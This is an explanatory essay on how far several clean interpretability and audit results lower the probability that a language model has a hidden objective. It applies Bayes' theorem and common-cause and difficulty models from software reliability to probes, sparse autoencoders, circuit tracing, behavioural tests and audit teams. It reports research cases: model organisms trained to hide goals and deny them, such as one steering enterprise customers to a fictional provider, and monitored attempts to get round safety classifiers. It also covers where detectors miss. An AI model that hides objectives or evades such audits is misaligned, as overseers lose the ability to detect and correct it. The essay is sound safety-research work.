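# How much assurance several clean interpretability and audit results give when the methods can fail together

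## What a clean result is and what one clean result shows

A large language model acquires its behaviour in training, and nobody writes out its eventual aims in advance. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers therefore examine models for hidden objectives, which are aims or dispositions that a model does not reveal in ordinary use, such as a habit of steering customers towards one supplier. White-box methods read or change the model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. A clean, or null, result is one in which the examiners find no sign of what they were looking for. Such a result is hard to interpret because it can occur either when the model is harmless or when the method cannot detect what the examiners are looking for.

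Developers now run several examinations on each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated behavioural audit, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of training data, analyses of the model's internals, and tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Monitoring found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that these served the user's task rather than any independent goal. It found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), malicious actions or evasion of oversight. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk "very low".

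In a simplified case, five examiners check the same model for a hidden objective. One uses a probe, one uses a sparse autoencoder, one traces circuits, one runs a behavioural test, and the last is an outside audit team. Before they start, the chance of a hidden objective is 10%, and none of them finds one. The chance is presumably lower after the first four clean results, but the fifth may lower it a good deal further or not at all, and we can't tell which from the number of examinations.

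### How the five examinations work

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and researchers rarely have examples of hidden objectives, so they train on a related property instead. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts labelled for whether the assistant knowingly states a falsehood. They then asked models with planted goals whether they had those goals, and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" A clean result here means that the probe's score for the labelled property stayed below a chosen threshold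 on these activations. A model may encode that property along several directions in its activations, and a single linear probe measures only one. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found between 20 and nearly 100 separate linear directions that encode deception, depending on the model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a "feature", and a person or another model writes a description of it. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) takes activations from 50 generic prompts at layer 50, lists the 50 strongest features at each token, and discards positions where the features share no theme. A clean result therefore means only that no listed feature that looked relevant was active on these prompts, at this layer, after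 this filtering.

A method's dictionary is the set of concepts or features in which it can express a finding. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test model that had learned about a list of biases in reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and exploited them. An SAE trained on generic text had features for individual quirks, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the concept that connected them. An auditor who searched that dictionary for the model's objective would have found nothing.

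Circuit tracing is a method for finding which features caused a particular output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used it to study the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Anthropic tried it on Claude Opus 4.6 in its 2026 alignment assessment of that model. It produces an attribution graph, which estimates the causal effect of SAE features on one specific completion. In one case described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", from an answer the model had already worked out, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool. The graph explains that one answer well. A clean result from circuit tracing means that no feature on the graph for the traced completion looked like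 part of a hidden objective. It covers only the completions that somebody traced, and the graph can contain only features that are in the SAE's dictionary.

A behavioural test does not examine the model's internals. It puts the model in a situation where a hidden objective would visibly change its behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) cast models as research assistants inside an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. It also studied whether models can distinguish such a scenario from real use, because a model that can may behave well only in the scenario. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 office and shopping tasks with some pressure to misreport, and used a language model as a judge to check each agent's report against the record of its actions. Claude Opus 5 had a clean result, with no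 deceptive report in the 472 runs on which the judge reached a decision.

If the runs were independent, finding no deceptive reports in 472 of them would put the rate of such reports on similar tasks below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. They are not quite independent, because the 477 tasks are variants of 257. The result does little to exclude a rarer behaviour, because a test of this size would miss something that occurred once in 10,000 runs about 95% of the time. It also doesn't show what the model does on other kinds of tasks, which is where a designer of hidden objectives would put one.

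An audit team chooses its own methods and follows up whatever looks odd. The usual test of such teams is an auditing game, in which the organisers plant an objective in a model and the team tries to find it without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found the planted objective. In their own experiments, they replaced people with an investigator agent, a language model that audits another model with a set of tools. The agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% using the best tool, which has a helper model write many fragments of raw text for the target to continue.

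These failures differ somewhat from clean results, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent must finish with ten guesses. A miss means that all ten guesses were wrong, not that the agent concluded there was nothing to find. In a real audit, a clean result means that a particular team, with the access and time it had, found no hypothesis it could support. The result therefore depends partly on the audit's budget. *How to train your model organism* (2026), for example, gives the auditing agent 15 turns, and each request for an interpretability reading uses two.

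### One clean result in Bayes' theorem

Two error rates describe a method. Its miss rate, m, is the probability of a null result when a hidden objective is present. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the probability of a positive result when no hidden objective is present. Given a prior probability p, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hidden objective after one clean result:

P(objective | null) = p·m / [p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

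If p = 10%, m = 0.4 and f = 0, then 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and the method misses 40 of them. It also returns a clean result for all 900 of the others, so 40 of the 940 clean results, or 4.3%, are wrong. One clean result from a method that catches 60% of hidden objectives therefore lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to 4.3%.

A method that always misses would return 1,000 clean results for the same models, 100 of them wrong, so a clean result would leave the probability of a problem at 10%. The reader may see the same report from either method.

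The two methods differ in their likelihood ratio, (1 − f)/m, which is how many times more probable a null is if the model is clean than if it has a hidden objective. For the first method the ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5, so a null raises the odds that the model is clean from 9:1 to 22.5:1. For the method that always misses, the ratio is 1, so a null leaves the odds unchanged. False alarms affect what a null shows much less than misses do. Raising f from zero to 10% for the first method increases the probability of a hidden objective after a null only from 4.3% to 4.7%.

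Separating the likelihood ratio from the final probability is useful because the 95.7% probability that the model is clean came mostly from the prior. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the model was not clean would still be at 29% after the same result. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) make a roughly similar distinction between two uses of lie detectors. A detector with moderate signal can contribute to an audit alongside other tools. A detector would need to be far more reliable to support a high-confidence claim that a model does not believe it has some goal, and they judge that use well out of reach for current methods.

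Nobody has a collection of real hidden objectives in capable models to test on, so researchers estimate m using model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour. How they plant the behaviour can affect how much of it shows up in tests. *How to train your model organism* found that a planted gender bias tended to be less visible in one white-box tool's output when the organism kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40). An organism may also lack the properties its makers intended. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

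So they trained 13 organisms whose written reasoning did state the hidden belief. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on these organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of 1 − m and 1 − f. At 0.50, m equals 1 − f, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a clean result gives no information. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since done better with more training data and larger probes on eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney's team. On five of the eight, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer) was between 90.4% and 99.7%.

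Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth organism to steer questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer, and to deny doing so. When the prompt marked the user as a free customer, it behaved like the original model. The probe detected 94% of the false denials under the enterprise prompt but only 2% under the free prompt, with a 2% false-alarm rate in both cases. They suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers "believes" it has no hidden goal, in which case the probe's result was correct but the auditor would still have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

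The table applies Bayes' theorem to measured rates, with a 10% prior. It treats a detector's miss rate on false statements as its miss rate on hidden objectives, which is generous, so the rows only illustrate how the effect of a null result depends on m. The last two rows are for a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Cooney's team found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold.

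| Detector and setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40% | 0% | 2.5 | 4.3% |
| Method that always misses | 100% | 0% | 1 | 10% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, enterprise prompt | 6% | 2% | 16 | 0.7% |
| Same organism, free prompt | 98% | 2% | 1 | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, looser threshold | 43.2% | 2% | 2.3 | 4.7% |
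| Same probe, stricter threshold | 81.1% | 1% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| 2025 linear probe, as published | at most 4% | 1% | about 25 | 0.4% |
| Same probe, after the correction by Cooney and colleagues | 26.8% | 1% | 3.7 | 2.9% |

The probe from *AgentDecept* has a near-perfect AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 21 of 37 deceptive runs at the looser threshold and 7 of 37 at the stricter one. (Its false-alarm rate is per turn and its detection rate per run, so the figures for both thresholds are approximate.) A clean result reported without its threshold could have come from either threshold. The miss rate depends on the method, its setting, the prompts and the kind of objective, and an auditor who does not know the miss rate has a further source of uncertainty.

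### Three things that people call independence

If two methods each miss 40% of hidden objectives and their miss rates can be multiplied, both miss 16%, and clean results from both lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 1.7%. Whether the rates can be multiplied depends on what makes the methods "independent", a word with at least three uses.

Independence between checks can mean that they use different techniques. A probe is a classifier trained with labels, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary without them, and a behavioural test doesn't use activations. Independence can also mean that different people run the checks. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's staff work for a different employer and have less reason to want a clean result. Both kinds of independence are useful, partly because they help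 guard against mistakes and conflicts of interest, but neither is a claim about how likely the checks are to fail together.

Two methods' miss probabilities, m₁ and m₂, can be multiplied only if the methods are conditionally independent. This means that when a model has a hidden objective, one method's miss does not change the probability that the other misses too, and when a model is clean, one method's result does not change the probability of the other's. The joint miss probability, which is the chance that both methods return a null on a model with a hidden objective, is then m₁ × m₂.

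The Bird Labs model shows that examinations can use different techniques, and be run by different organisations, but still miss a problem for the same reason. Suppose an auditor probes the model with the free-customer prompt in place and finds nothing. A colleague then runs a behavioural test, asking about chips under the same prompt, and gets the original model's ordinary answers. An outside team receives the same set-up and gets those answers too. All three miss the problem because they used the same prompt. Once the first examination has missed it, the others are almost certain to miss it as well, so the third clean result adds almost nothing to the first.

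Misses can also be independent when one person runs the same tool twice. Suppose an objective shows itself in a random 60% of test sessions, whatever the topic or prompt. Two sessions with fresh draws will then both miss it 16% of the time (40% × 40%). Independence depends on whether the cause of one miss also contributes to the other.

Agreement between methods on ordinary models is poor evidence about whether their misses overlap. Even if the misses are independent, the results are correlated, because both depend on whether there is anything to find. In the worked example, a second method with the same miss rate has a 94% chance of a clean result before the first result is known. If the first result is clean, that chance rises to 97.4%, because the model is now more likely to have no hidden objective. On models with no hidden objective, methods without false alarms always agree, whether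 or not their misses would overlap. Measuring the overlap requires models in which something is known to be hidden.

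## How several miss rates combine

When several methods all return clean results, and none of them raises false alarms, the joint miss probability, J, takes the place of m in Bayes' theorem. J is hard to find in general, but if the methods are conditionally independent, it is the product of their miss rates. Five such methods that each miss 40% of hidden objectives jointly miss 0.4⁵, or about 0.010. If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, about one of those 100 gets past all five methods. That model is one of roughly 901 with five clean results, so the probability of a hidden objective falls from 10% to 0.11%.

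Suppose we drop the assumption of independence and keep only the miss rates. Take 100 models with hidden objectives and two methods that each miss 40 of them. The two groups of 40 could be the same models, in which case both methods miss 40, or they could have no model in common, in which case at least one method finds every objective. For any miss rates a and b,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b)

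The upper limit holds because two methods cannot jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. The lower limit is above zero only when the miss rates add up to more than 1, because the two groups of misses then have to overlap. For example, two methods that each miss 70% must jointly miss at least 40%. For n methods, the upper limit is the smallest miss rate, and the lower limit is the sum of the miss rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.

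Five methods that each have a miss rate of 0.4 can therefore have any J between 0 and 0.4, so the probability of a hidden objective can be anything from zero to 4.3%. At the top of that range, the last four clean results add no assurance beyond the first. Measuring each method's miss rate more accurately would not narrow the range.

For two methods, a correlation ρ between their misses supplies the missing information. The covariance of two events is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives ρ. Rearranging,

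J = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With a = b = 0.4, this becomes J = 0.16 + 0.24ρ. J rises linearly from 0.16 when the misses are independent (ρ = 0) to 0.4 when the second method misses everything the first one missed (ρ = 1). As before, the correlation must be measured on models that have a hidden objective.

False alarms make little difference here either. If each of five methods raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models, the probability that a clean model passes all five is between 50% and 90%, however the false alarms depend on each other. If misses are independent, the final probability is then between 0.13% and 0.23%. Dependence among misses can change it far more, so the calculations below again assume no false alarms.

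### Misses with a common cause

In the Bird Labs example, three examinations failed because of the prompt they shared. Reliability engineers have a standard model for this kind of failure, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to AI agents and their auditors as part of a scheme for grading an auditor's independence. The same algebra works for a set of audit methods.

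Suppose that, when a hidden objective is present, there is a probability γ of a common-cause miss, an event that makes every method miss at once. Otherwise each method misses on its own with probability q, independently of the others. A single method's miss rate is then

m = γ + (1 − γ)q

and the joint miss probability of n methods is

J = γ + (1 − γ)qⁿ

Adding methods brings qⁿ closer to zero but doesn't change γ, so J can't fall below γ. The beta factor, β = γ/m, is the share of a method's misses that come from the common cause.

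If m = 0.4 and β = 0.5, half of each method's misses have the common cause, so γ = 0.2 and q = 0.25. Among 100 models with hidden objectives, all the methods miss the same 20. Each method also misses a quarter of the remaining 80, which brings its total to 40. All five methods miss the first 20 and, on average, less than a tenth of one model from the rest. J is therefore 0.201, and the probability of a hidden objective after five clean results is 2.2%, nearly 20 times what it would be if the methods were independent. The five methods give only as much assurance as 1.75 independent ones, because 0.4 to the power 1.75 is also 0.201.

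The first few clean results account for most of the drop. A second clean result lowers the probability from 4.3% to 2.7%, and a third lowers it to 2.3%. The fifth lowers it only from 2.21% to 2.18%, and a hundred more would leave it at 2.17%.

β isn't the same thing as the correlation, though the two are easy to confuse. Substituting the two-method J into the correlation formula gives Ghanem and Al-Bander's expression ρ = γ(1 − q)/m, or β(1 − q). With β = 0.5 the correlation is 0.375. The two are equal only at the extremes: when there is no common cause both are zero, and when every miss has the common cause both are 1.

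Methods may share several components. If each shared component c causes a common miss with probability γ_c, independently of the others, the floor on the combined miss rate is one minus the product of the terms (1 − γ_c). Suppose shared prompts cause a common miss 10% of the time and shared training data 11% of the time. The floor is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.89, or about 0.2. Replacing the shared prompts would lower it to 0.11, and five clean results would then leave a probability of about 1.2% rather than 2.2%. Adding any number of methods that use the old prompts would help less.

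Ghanem and Al-Bander draw a similar conclusion about auditors. One auditor that shares nothing with the system under audit does better than an unlimited panel of auditors that share the system's components, provided the product of the two independent miss rates is below γ. In the worked example, two fully independent methods have a combined miss rate of 16%, compared with 20% for an unlimited number of methods that share the common cause.

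The result depends on the probability that a particular shared component causes a common miss, which the authors acknowledge auditors cannot currently estimate. They also acknowledge that the formula overstates the floor if two components fail through the same mechanism. For a rough sense of scale, Ghanem and Al-Bander report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, gives an expected β of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics, whereas they infer a value of up to 0.46 for a panel of language-model judges. Even at β = 0.05, the top of the engineering range, five clean results leave a probability of 0.32%, almost three times the independent figure, because the independent part of the joint miss has fallen to 1%, below the 2% floor.

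The model also treats methods with no shared component as independent. Experience with software suggests that this is too optimistic.

### Dependence with nothing shared

In N-version programming, separate people write several programs to the same specification. A computer runs all of them and takes the majority output. The claimed gain in reliability rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption.

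Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

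The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million cases, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The common faults did not come from copied code, and in a preliminary analysis each one involved versions from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a machine with limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees. That omission made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because their algorithms used the angle differently, but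 the first failed whenever the second did. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version with several of the common faults.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one problem and did not claim that N-version programming fails to improve reliability. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about the work. The size of the effect doesn't transfer directly to audits. Two methods that each miss 40% can jointly miss at most 2.5 times as much as independence implies, since their joint miss rate J can't exceed 0.4. For five such methods, the limit is about 39 times.

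Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had offered a theoretical explanation a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a large population of programmers and asked what proportion would write a program that fails on a given input. They called this proportion, as it varies over inputs, the intensity function, and later writers called it the difficulty function. If some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes a second failure more likely even if the two programmers share nothing except the problem.

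In an audit, a method takes the place of a program, and a hidden objective takes the place of an input. Let h be the probability that a method misses a particular hidden objective. Two methods that have the same difficulty function and work separately both miss that objective with probability h². Averaging over the objectives that might be present,

J = E[h²] = (E[h])² + Var(h)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The average of h is the miss rate m, so J exceeds the independent value, m², by exactly the variance of the difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if difficulty is constant, apart from inputs that have no chance of occurring. They illustrated it with coins. If conditions are equally likely to give both of two coins a 40% or a 60% chance of tails, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both do so 26% of the time rather than 25%.

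The methods in this argument are independent if we know which hidden objective the model has. An auditor knows only that the model has one, so for the auditor the methods are not independent.

The variance can come from the operating environment as well as the problem. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes earlier models that showed the same effect in redundant systems whose components fail at different rates in different environments. Whenever failure rates vary in this way, we should expect the system to be less reliable than it would be if its components failed independently.

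Suppose half of hidden objectives are easy and half are hard, and each method misses an easy one with probability 0.1 and a hard one with probability 0.7. Each method's average miss rate is still 0.4. Two methods both miss 0.01 of the easy objectives and 0.49 of the hard ones, for an average of 0.25, the same as in the common-cause example. Adding a third method makes the joint miss rates in the two examples differ.

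| Clean results | Independent misses: J (probability) | Common cause, β = 0.5: J (probability) | Varying difficulty: J (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 (4.3%) | 0.400 (4.3%) | 0.400 (4.3%) |
| 2 | 0.160 (1.7%) | 0.250 (2.7%) | 0.250 (2.7%) |
| 3 | 0.064 (0.71%) | 0.213 (2.3%) | 0.172 (1.9%) |
| 5 | 0.010 (0.11%) | 0.201 (2.2%) | 0.084 (0.93%) |
| 10 | 0.0001 (0.001%) | 0.200 (2.2%) | 0.014 (0.16%) |
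| 20 | below 0.0001 (below 0.001%) | 0.200 (2.2%) | 0.0004 (0.004%) |

The percentages are the probability of a hidden objective, starting from 10%. When difficulty varies, this probability keeps falling toward zero as clean results accumulate. After a few clean results, any remaining objective is almost certainly hard to find, but the next method still has a 30% chance of finding it. In the common-cause case, the sixth method has a 0.3% chance of finding an objective that the first five missed.

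The difficulty model gives exactly the same figures as the common-cause model if 20% of hidden objectives have a difficulty of 1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.25. The combined miss rate therefore has a floor if some objectives are impossible for every method to find. A difficulty of 0.99 would be almost as bad in practice, because 20 methods would all miss such an objective 82% of the time.

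What an auditor should do depends on why the methods miss together. A new prompt may remove the problem if they all miss because of a shared prompt, but it won't help if the objective barely affects anything the methods can measure. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this limit on their own model. Some of the correlation between auditors comes from faults that are hard for every auditor to find, and removing shared components doesn't remove that part.

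Adding another audit method can't increase the chance that a hidden objective goes undetected, because the objective goes undetected only if every method misses it. Eckhardt and Lee also found that extra versions can make a system worse, but their systems take a majority vote. On an input that more than half of programmers get wrong, a larger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority.

An organisation brings back the majority problem if, to avoid false alarms, it acts only when at least three of five methods report something. In the varying-difficulty example, the chance that three or more methods miss is 84% for a hard objective and 1% for an easy one. The organisation would fail to act on 42% of hidden objectives, slightly more than if it had used one method and acted on every positive result.

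### Methods that are good at different things

So far every method has found the same objectives hard. Nothing requires this, and Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different ways of developing software, a practice they called forced diversity. Each way has its own difficulty function. With functions A and B, the joint miss is

J = E[A·B] = E[A]·E[B] + Cov(A, B)

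Here the covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the objectives that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two together miss fewer objectives than two independent methods would. Littlewood extended Hughes's model of redundant hardware and showed that, at least in theory, forced diversity can also make redundant components fail together less often than independent ones would.

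Suppose the first method still misses 10% of easy objectives and 70% of hard ones, while a second misses 70% of easy objectives and 10% of hard ones. Each still misses 40% overall. The probability that both miss an objective of either kind is 0.1 × 0.7, so J is 0.07, compared with 0.16 for independent methods and 0.25 for two methods that find the same objectives hard. Clean results from both methods lower the probability of a hidden objective to 0.8%, which is lower than it would be after five clean results from methods that all find the same objectives hard.

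Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate diversity for certain one-out-of-n systems, which work if at least one of their n versions works. A set of audits resembles such a system, because only one method has to find the objective. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple result for systems that need two of three versions to be right without constraints that nobody can check in practice.

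Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) conceded in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that negative covariance may be unlikely for different versions of a program, but thought it more plausible for different ways of finding faults in one program. Auditing one AI model is closer to the second case. Testing and static analysis (checking the code without running it), for instance, may be good at finding different faults.

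Their model gives each possible fault its own probability of escaping a technique. They proved that repeating one technique never does better than independence would predict, and does worse whenever some faults are harder for it to find than others. This is true even when every repetition uses fresh random tests. A first round of testing that finds little is a reason to expect less from a second. Two different techniques do worse than independence would predict only if their escape probabilities have a positive covariance across faults.

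An auditor who chooses methods by their individual miss rates can therefore end up with a worse combination. Suppose the auditor already has a method that misses 10% of easy objectives and 70% of hard ones, and must choose a second. One option has the same miss rates, for 40% overall. The other misses 90% of easy objectives and 30% of hard ones, for 60% overall. Despite its higher overall miss rate, the second option is the better addition, because it gives a joint miss rate of 15% instead of 25%.

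Mixing methods still helps as the number of methods grows. Five methods jointly miss about 0.2% of hidden objectives if three have one pattern of miss rates and two have the reverse, compared with 1% if all five are independent and 8% if all five have the same pattern. These figures assume that the methods miss independently for any given kind of objective. If there is also a chance that one bad prompt makes all five miss, the joint miss rate again cannot be lower than that chance, however different the methods are.

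Faults also differ in their consequences. Littlewood and colleagues repeated their analysis with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail, since a technique may be efficient at finding faults that hardly matter. An auditor could similarly weight hidden objectives by the harm they would do. If the hard half of objectives accounted for 90% of the expected harm, the method that misses 40% of objectives would miss 64% of the harm, and five methods with the same miss rates on each half would jointly miss 15% of it rather than 8%. Objectives that a model hides well seem likely to be among the more harmful ones, though this can't be inferred from the miss-rate models used here.

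### What measurements on pairs leave open

The natural way to measure overlap is to run two methods on a set of model organisms and count how often both miss. In the worked example, both methods would miss 25% of the time, with a correlation of 0.375, whether or not there was a floor. Testing every pair among the five methods would not show whether there was one, because every pair would have the same joint miss rate and correlation in either case.

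Pairwise results do limit how high the floor can be. For methods with the same difficulty function, if m is the miss rate and J₂ is the joint miss of a pair,

largest possible floor = (J₂ − m²) / (1 − 2m + J₂)

The highest floor on the joint miss rate that the pairwise data allow is the excess of the probability that both methods miss over its value under independence, divided by the probability that both find the objective. Here that limit is 0.09/0.45, or 0.2. The common-cause model has the same floor, so it gives the most pessimistic reading of a long series of clean results that the pairwise data allow. The lowest possible floor is zero.

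Ghanem and Al-Bander give a second example and credit the point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.4375, the joint miss rate in the common-cause model has a floor of about 4.6%, however many reviewers are added. A model in which difficulty varies smoothly over a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) gives the same results for one or two reviewers but has no floor. Three reviewers jointly miss 4.65% in the common-cause model and 3.20% in the beta model, while nine jointly miss 4.64% and 0.94%.

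Telling the two apart therefore takes at least three methods, and in practice three may not be enough. In the running example, all three methods miss 21% of objectives with a common cause and 17% with varying difficulty. Separating those rates by two standard errors would take roughly 400 planted objectives. With all five methods, the rates are 20% and 8%, and about 50 planted objectives would be enough. A low floor is much harder to detect. Ghanem and Al-Bander fitted a mixture with a 1% floor to the same pairwise figures, and its three-reviewer miss rate was 3.33%, compared with 3.20% with no floor.

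Software engineers faced a more extreme form of this problem. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and concluded that assessors cannot reasonably assume that different versions of a program fail independently. Assessors therefore have to determine how dependent the versions are, which is hard. For flight-control software, regulators usually require no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify independence at this level of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming it.

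Audits of AI models need far fewer than a billion trials. If at least one of the five methods found each of 300 planted objectives, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that J is below 1% for objectives of that kind. This test measures J directly, so the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about independence, correlation or floors. But the planted objectives must be about as hard to find as real ones. If most of them were easy, the auditor would underestimate both the miss rates and the overlap.

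### The effective number of methods

It is tempting to summarise all this in one number, such as "these five methods are worth two". Survey statisticians have a formula for such a number. Interviews with five people from the same household tell a pollster less about a city than interviews with five strangers, because members of a household tend to agree. If each pair of answers has correlation ρ, then n answers are worth

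n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For n independent yes-or-no answers with probability m of a yes, the average has variance m(1 − m)/n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and n_eff is the number of independent answers that would have the same variance. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the formula to argue that with a correlation of 0.5, no number of auditors sharing the same components supplies more than two opinions.

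For five methods with ρ = 0.375, the formula gives an effective number of 5/2.5 = 2.0 in both the common-cause and varying-difficulty examples. With that number, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.4² = 0.16 and a 1.7% probability of a hidden objective. The true probability is 2.2% in the common-cause example, where the five methods all miss together as often as 1.75 independent methods would, and 0.93% in the varying-difficulty example, where the equivalent number is 2.7.

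The mismatch arises because n_eff describes how much an average varies. On a model with a hidden objective, the number of misses among the five methods has a mean of 2 and a variance of 3 in both examples. Those two figures don't determine the probability that all five miss. A pollster who averages answers can use n_eff safely, but an auditor with five clean results needs to know how often all five methods miss together.

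The gap between n_eff and the equivalent number of independent methods grows with more methods. For 20 methods at the same correlation, n_eff is 2.5, and it can never exceed 2.7 however many methods are used. In the common-cause example, those 20 methods are equivalent to 1.76 independent ones, so n_eff is too high. Under varying difficulty, they are equivalent to about 8.5, so n_eff is too low and the equivalent number isn't limited to 2.7.

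## When the reliability of the tools is itself in doubt

The calculations so far treat each method's miss rate as a known number, but often the auditor doesn't know whether a tool works at all on the model being audited. A probe trained on one kind of lie may not respond to another, and a bug in the code that collects activations could keep every score low. An average miss rate of 40% might describe a tool that misses a random 40% of hidden objectives, or one that misses far fewer when it works but may be broken.

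Suppose a tool has a 2/3 chance of working, in which case it misses 10% of hidden objectives, and a 1/3 chance of being blind, in which case it returns a clean result whatever the model contains. Its average miss rate is (2/3 × 0.1) + (1/3 × 1) = 0.4, so one clean result lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 4.3%, as before. Four more clean runs of the same tool lower it only to 3.6%, even if a working tool's misses are independent from run to run, because all five runs miss with probability (2/3 × 0.1⁵) + 1/3, or just over a third. (This is the common-cause model with γ = 1/3.) Clean results from five different tools, each with these same probabilities, lower it to 0.11% if one tool's blindness doesn't make another's more likely, because all five then miss with probability 0.4⁵.

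The auditor also learns very little about the tool from repeated clean results. After five of them, the probability that the tool works has fallen only from 66.7% to 64.3%, because a working tool would also return five clean results on any harmless model. To learn more, the auditor has to run a positive control, in which the tool must find something the auditor knows is present, such as an objective planted in a model organism. A tool that always returns clean results would fail this test, so a tool that passes must work. One clean result from it then leaves a 1.1% probability that the audited model is harmful.

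| Evidence | Joint miss probability | Probability of a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| One clean result, untested tool | 0.400 | 4.3% |
| Five clean results, same untested tool | 0.333 | 3.6% |
| Two untested tools with separate fates | 0.160 | 1.7% |
| One clean result, tool that passed a positive control | 0.100 | 1.1% |
| Five untested tools with separate fates | 0.010 | 0.11% |

A tool that fails one control may still work and have missed by chance, but the probability of that is only 1/6. If such a tool then gives a clean result, the probability that the problem is present is still 8.6%.

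The figure of 2/3 is hard to justify. Halpern and Pucella (2014), in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, consider a robot whose distance sensor came from one of two factories, one of which makes more reliable sensors. The same sensor supplies every reading, so all the readings share its reliability. They calculate the weight of the evidence under each possibility and keep the whole range instead of averaging. If we do the same for five clean results from one tool, the probability of a hidden objective is about 0.0001% if the tool works and 10% if it is blind. More clean runs lower the first figure but don't change the second.

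### The argument for varied evidence

The idea that five different tools are better than five runs of one tool is an instance of what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis. As Claveau and Grenier state it in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. In an audit, the hypothesis is that the model is clean, and each clean result is evidence for it.

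1. Each result, taken alone, is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
2. Different methods go wrong for different reasons. Given the truth or falsity of the hypothesis, one method's result therefore doesn't change the probability of another's.
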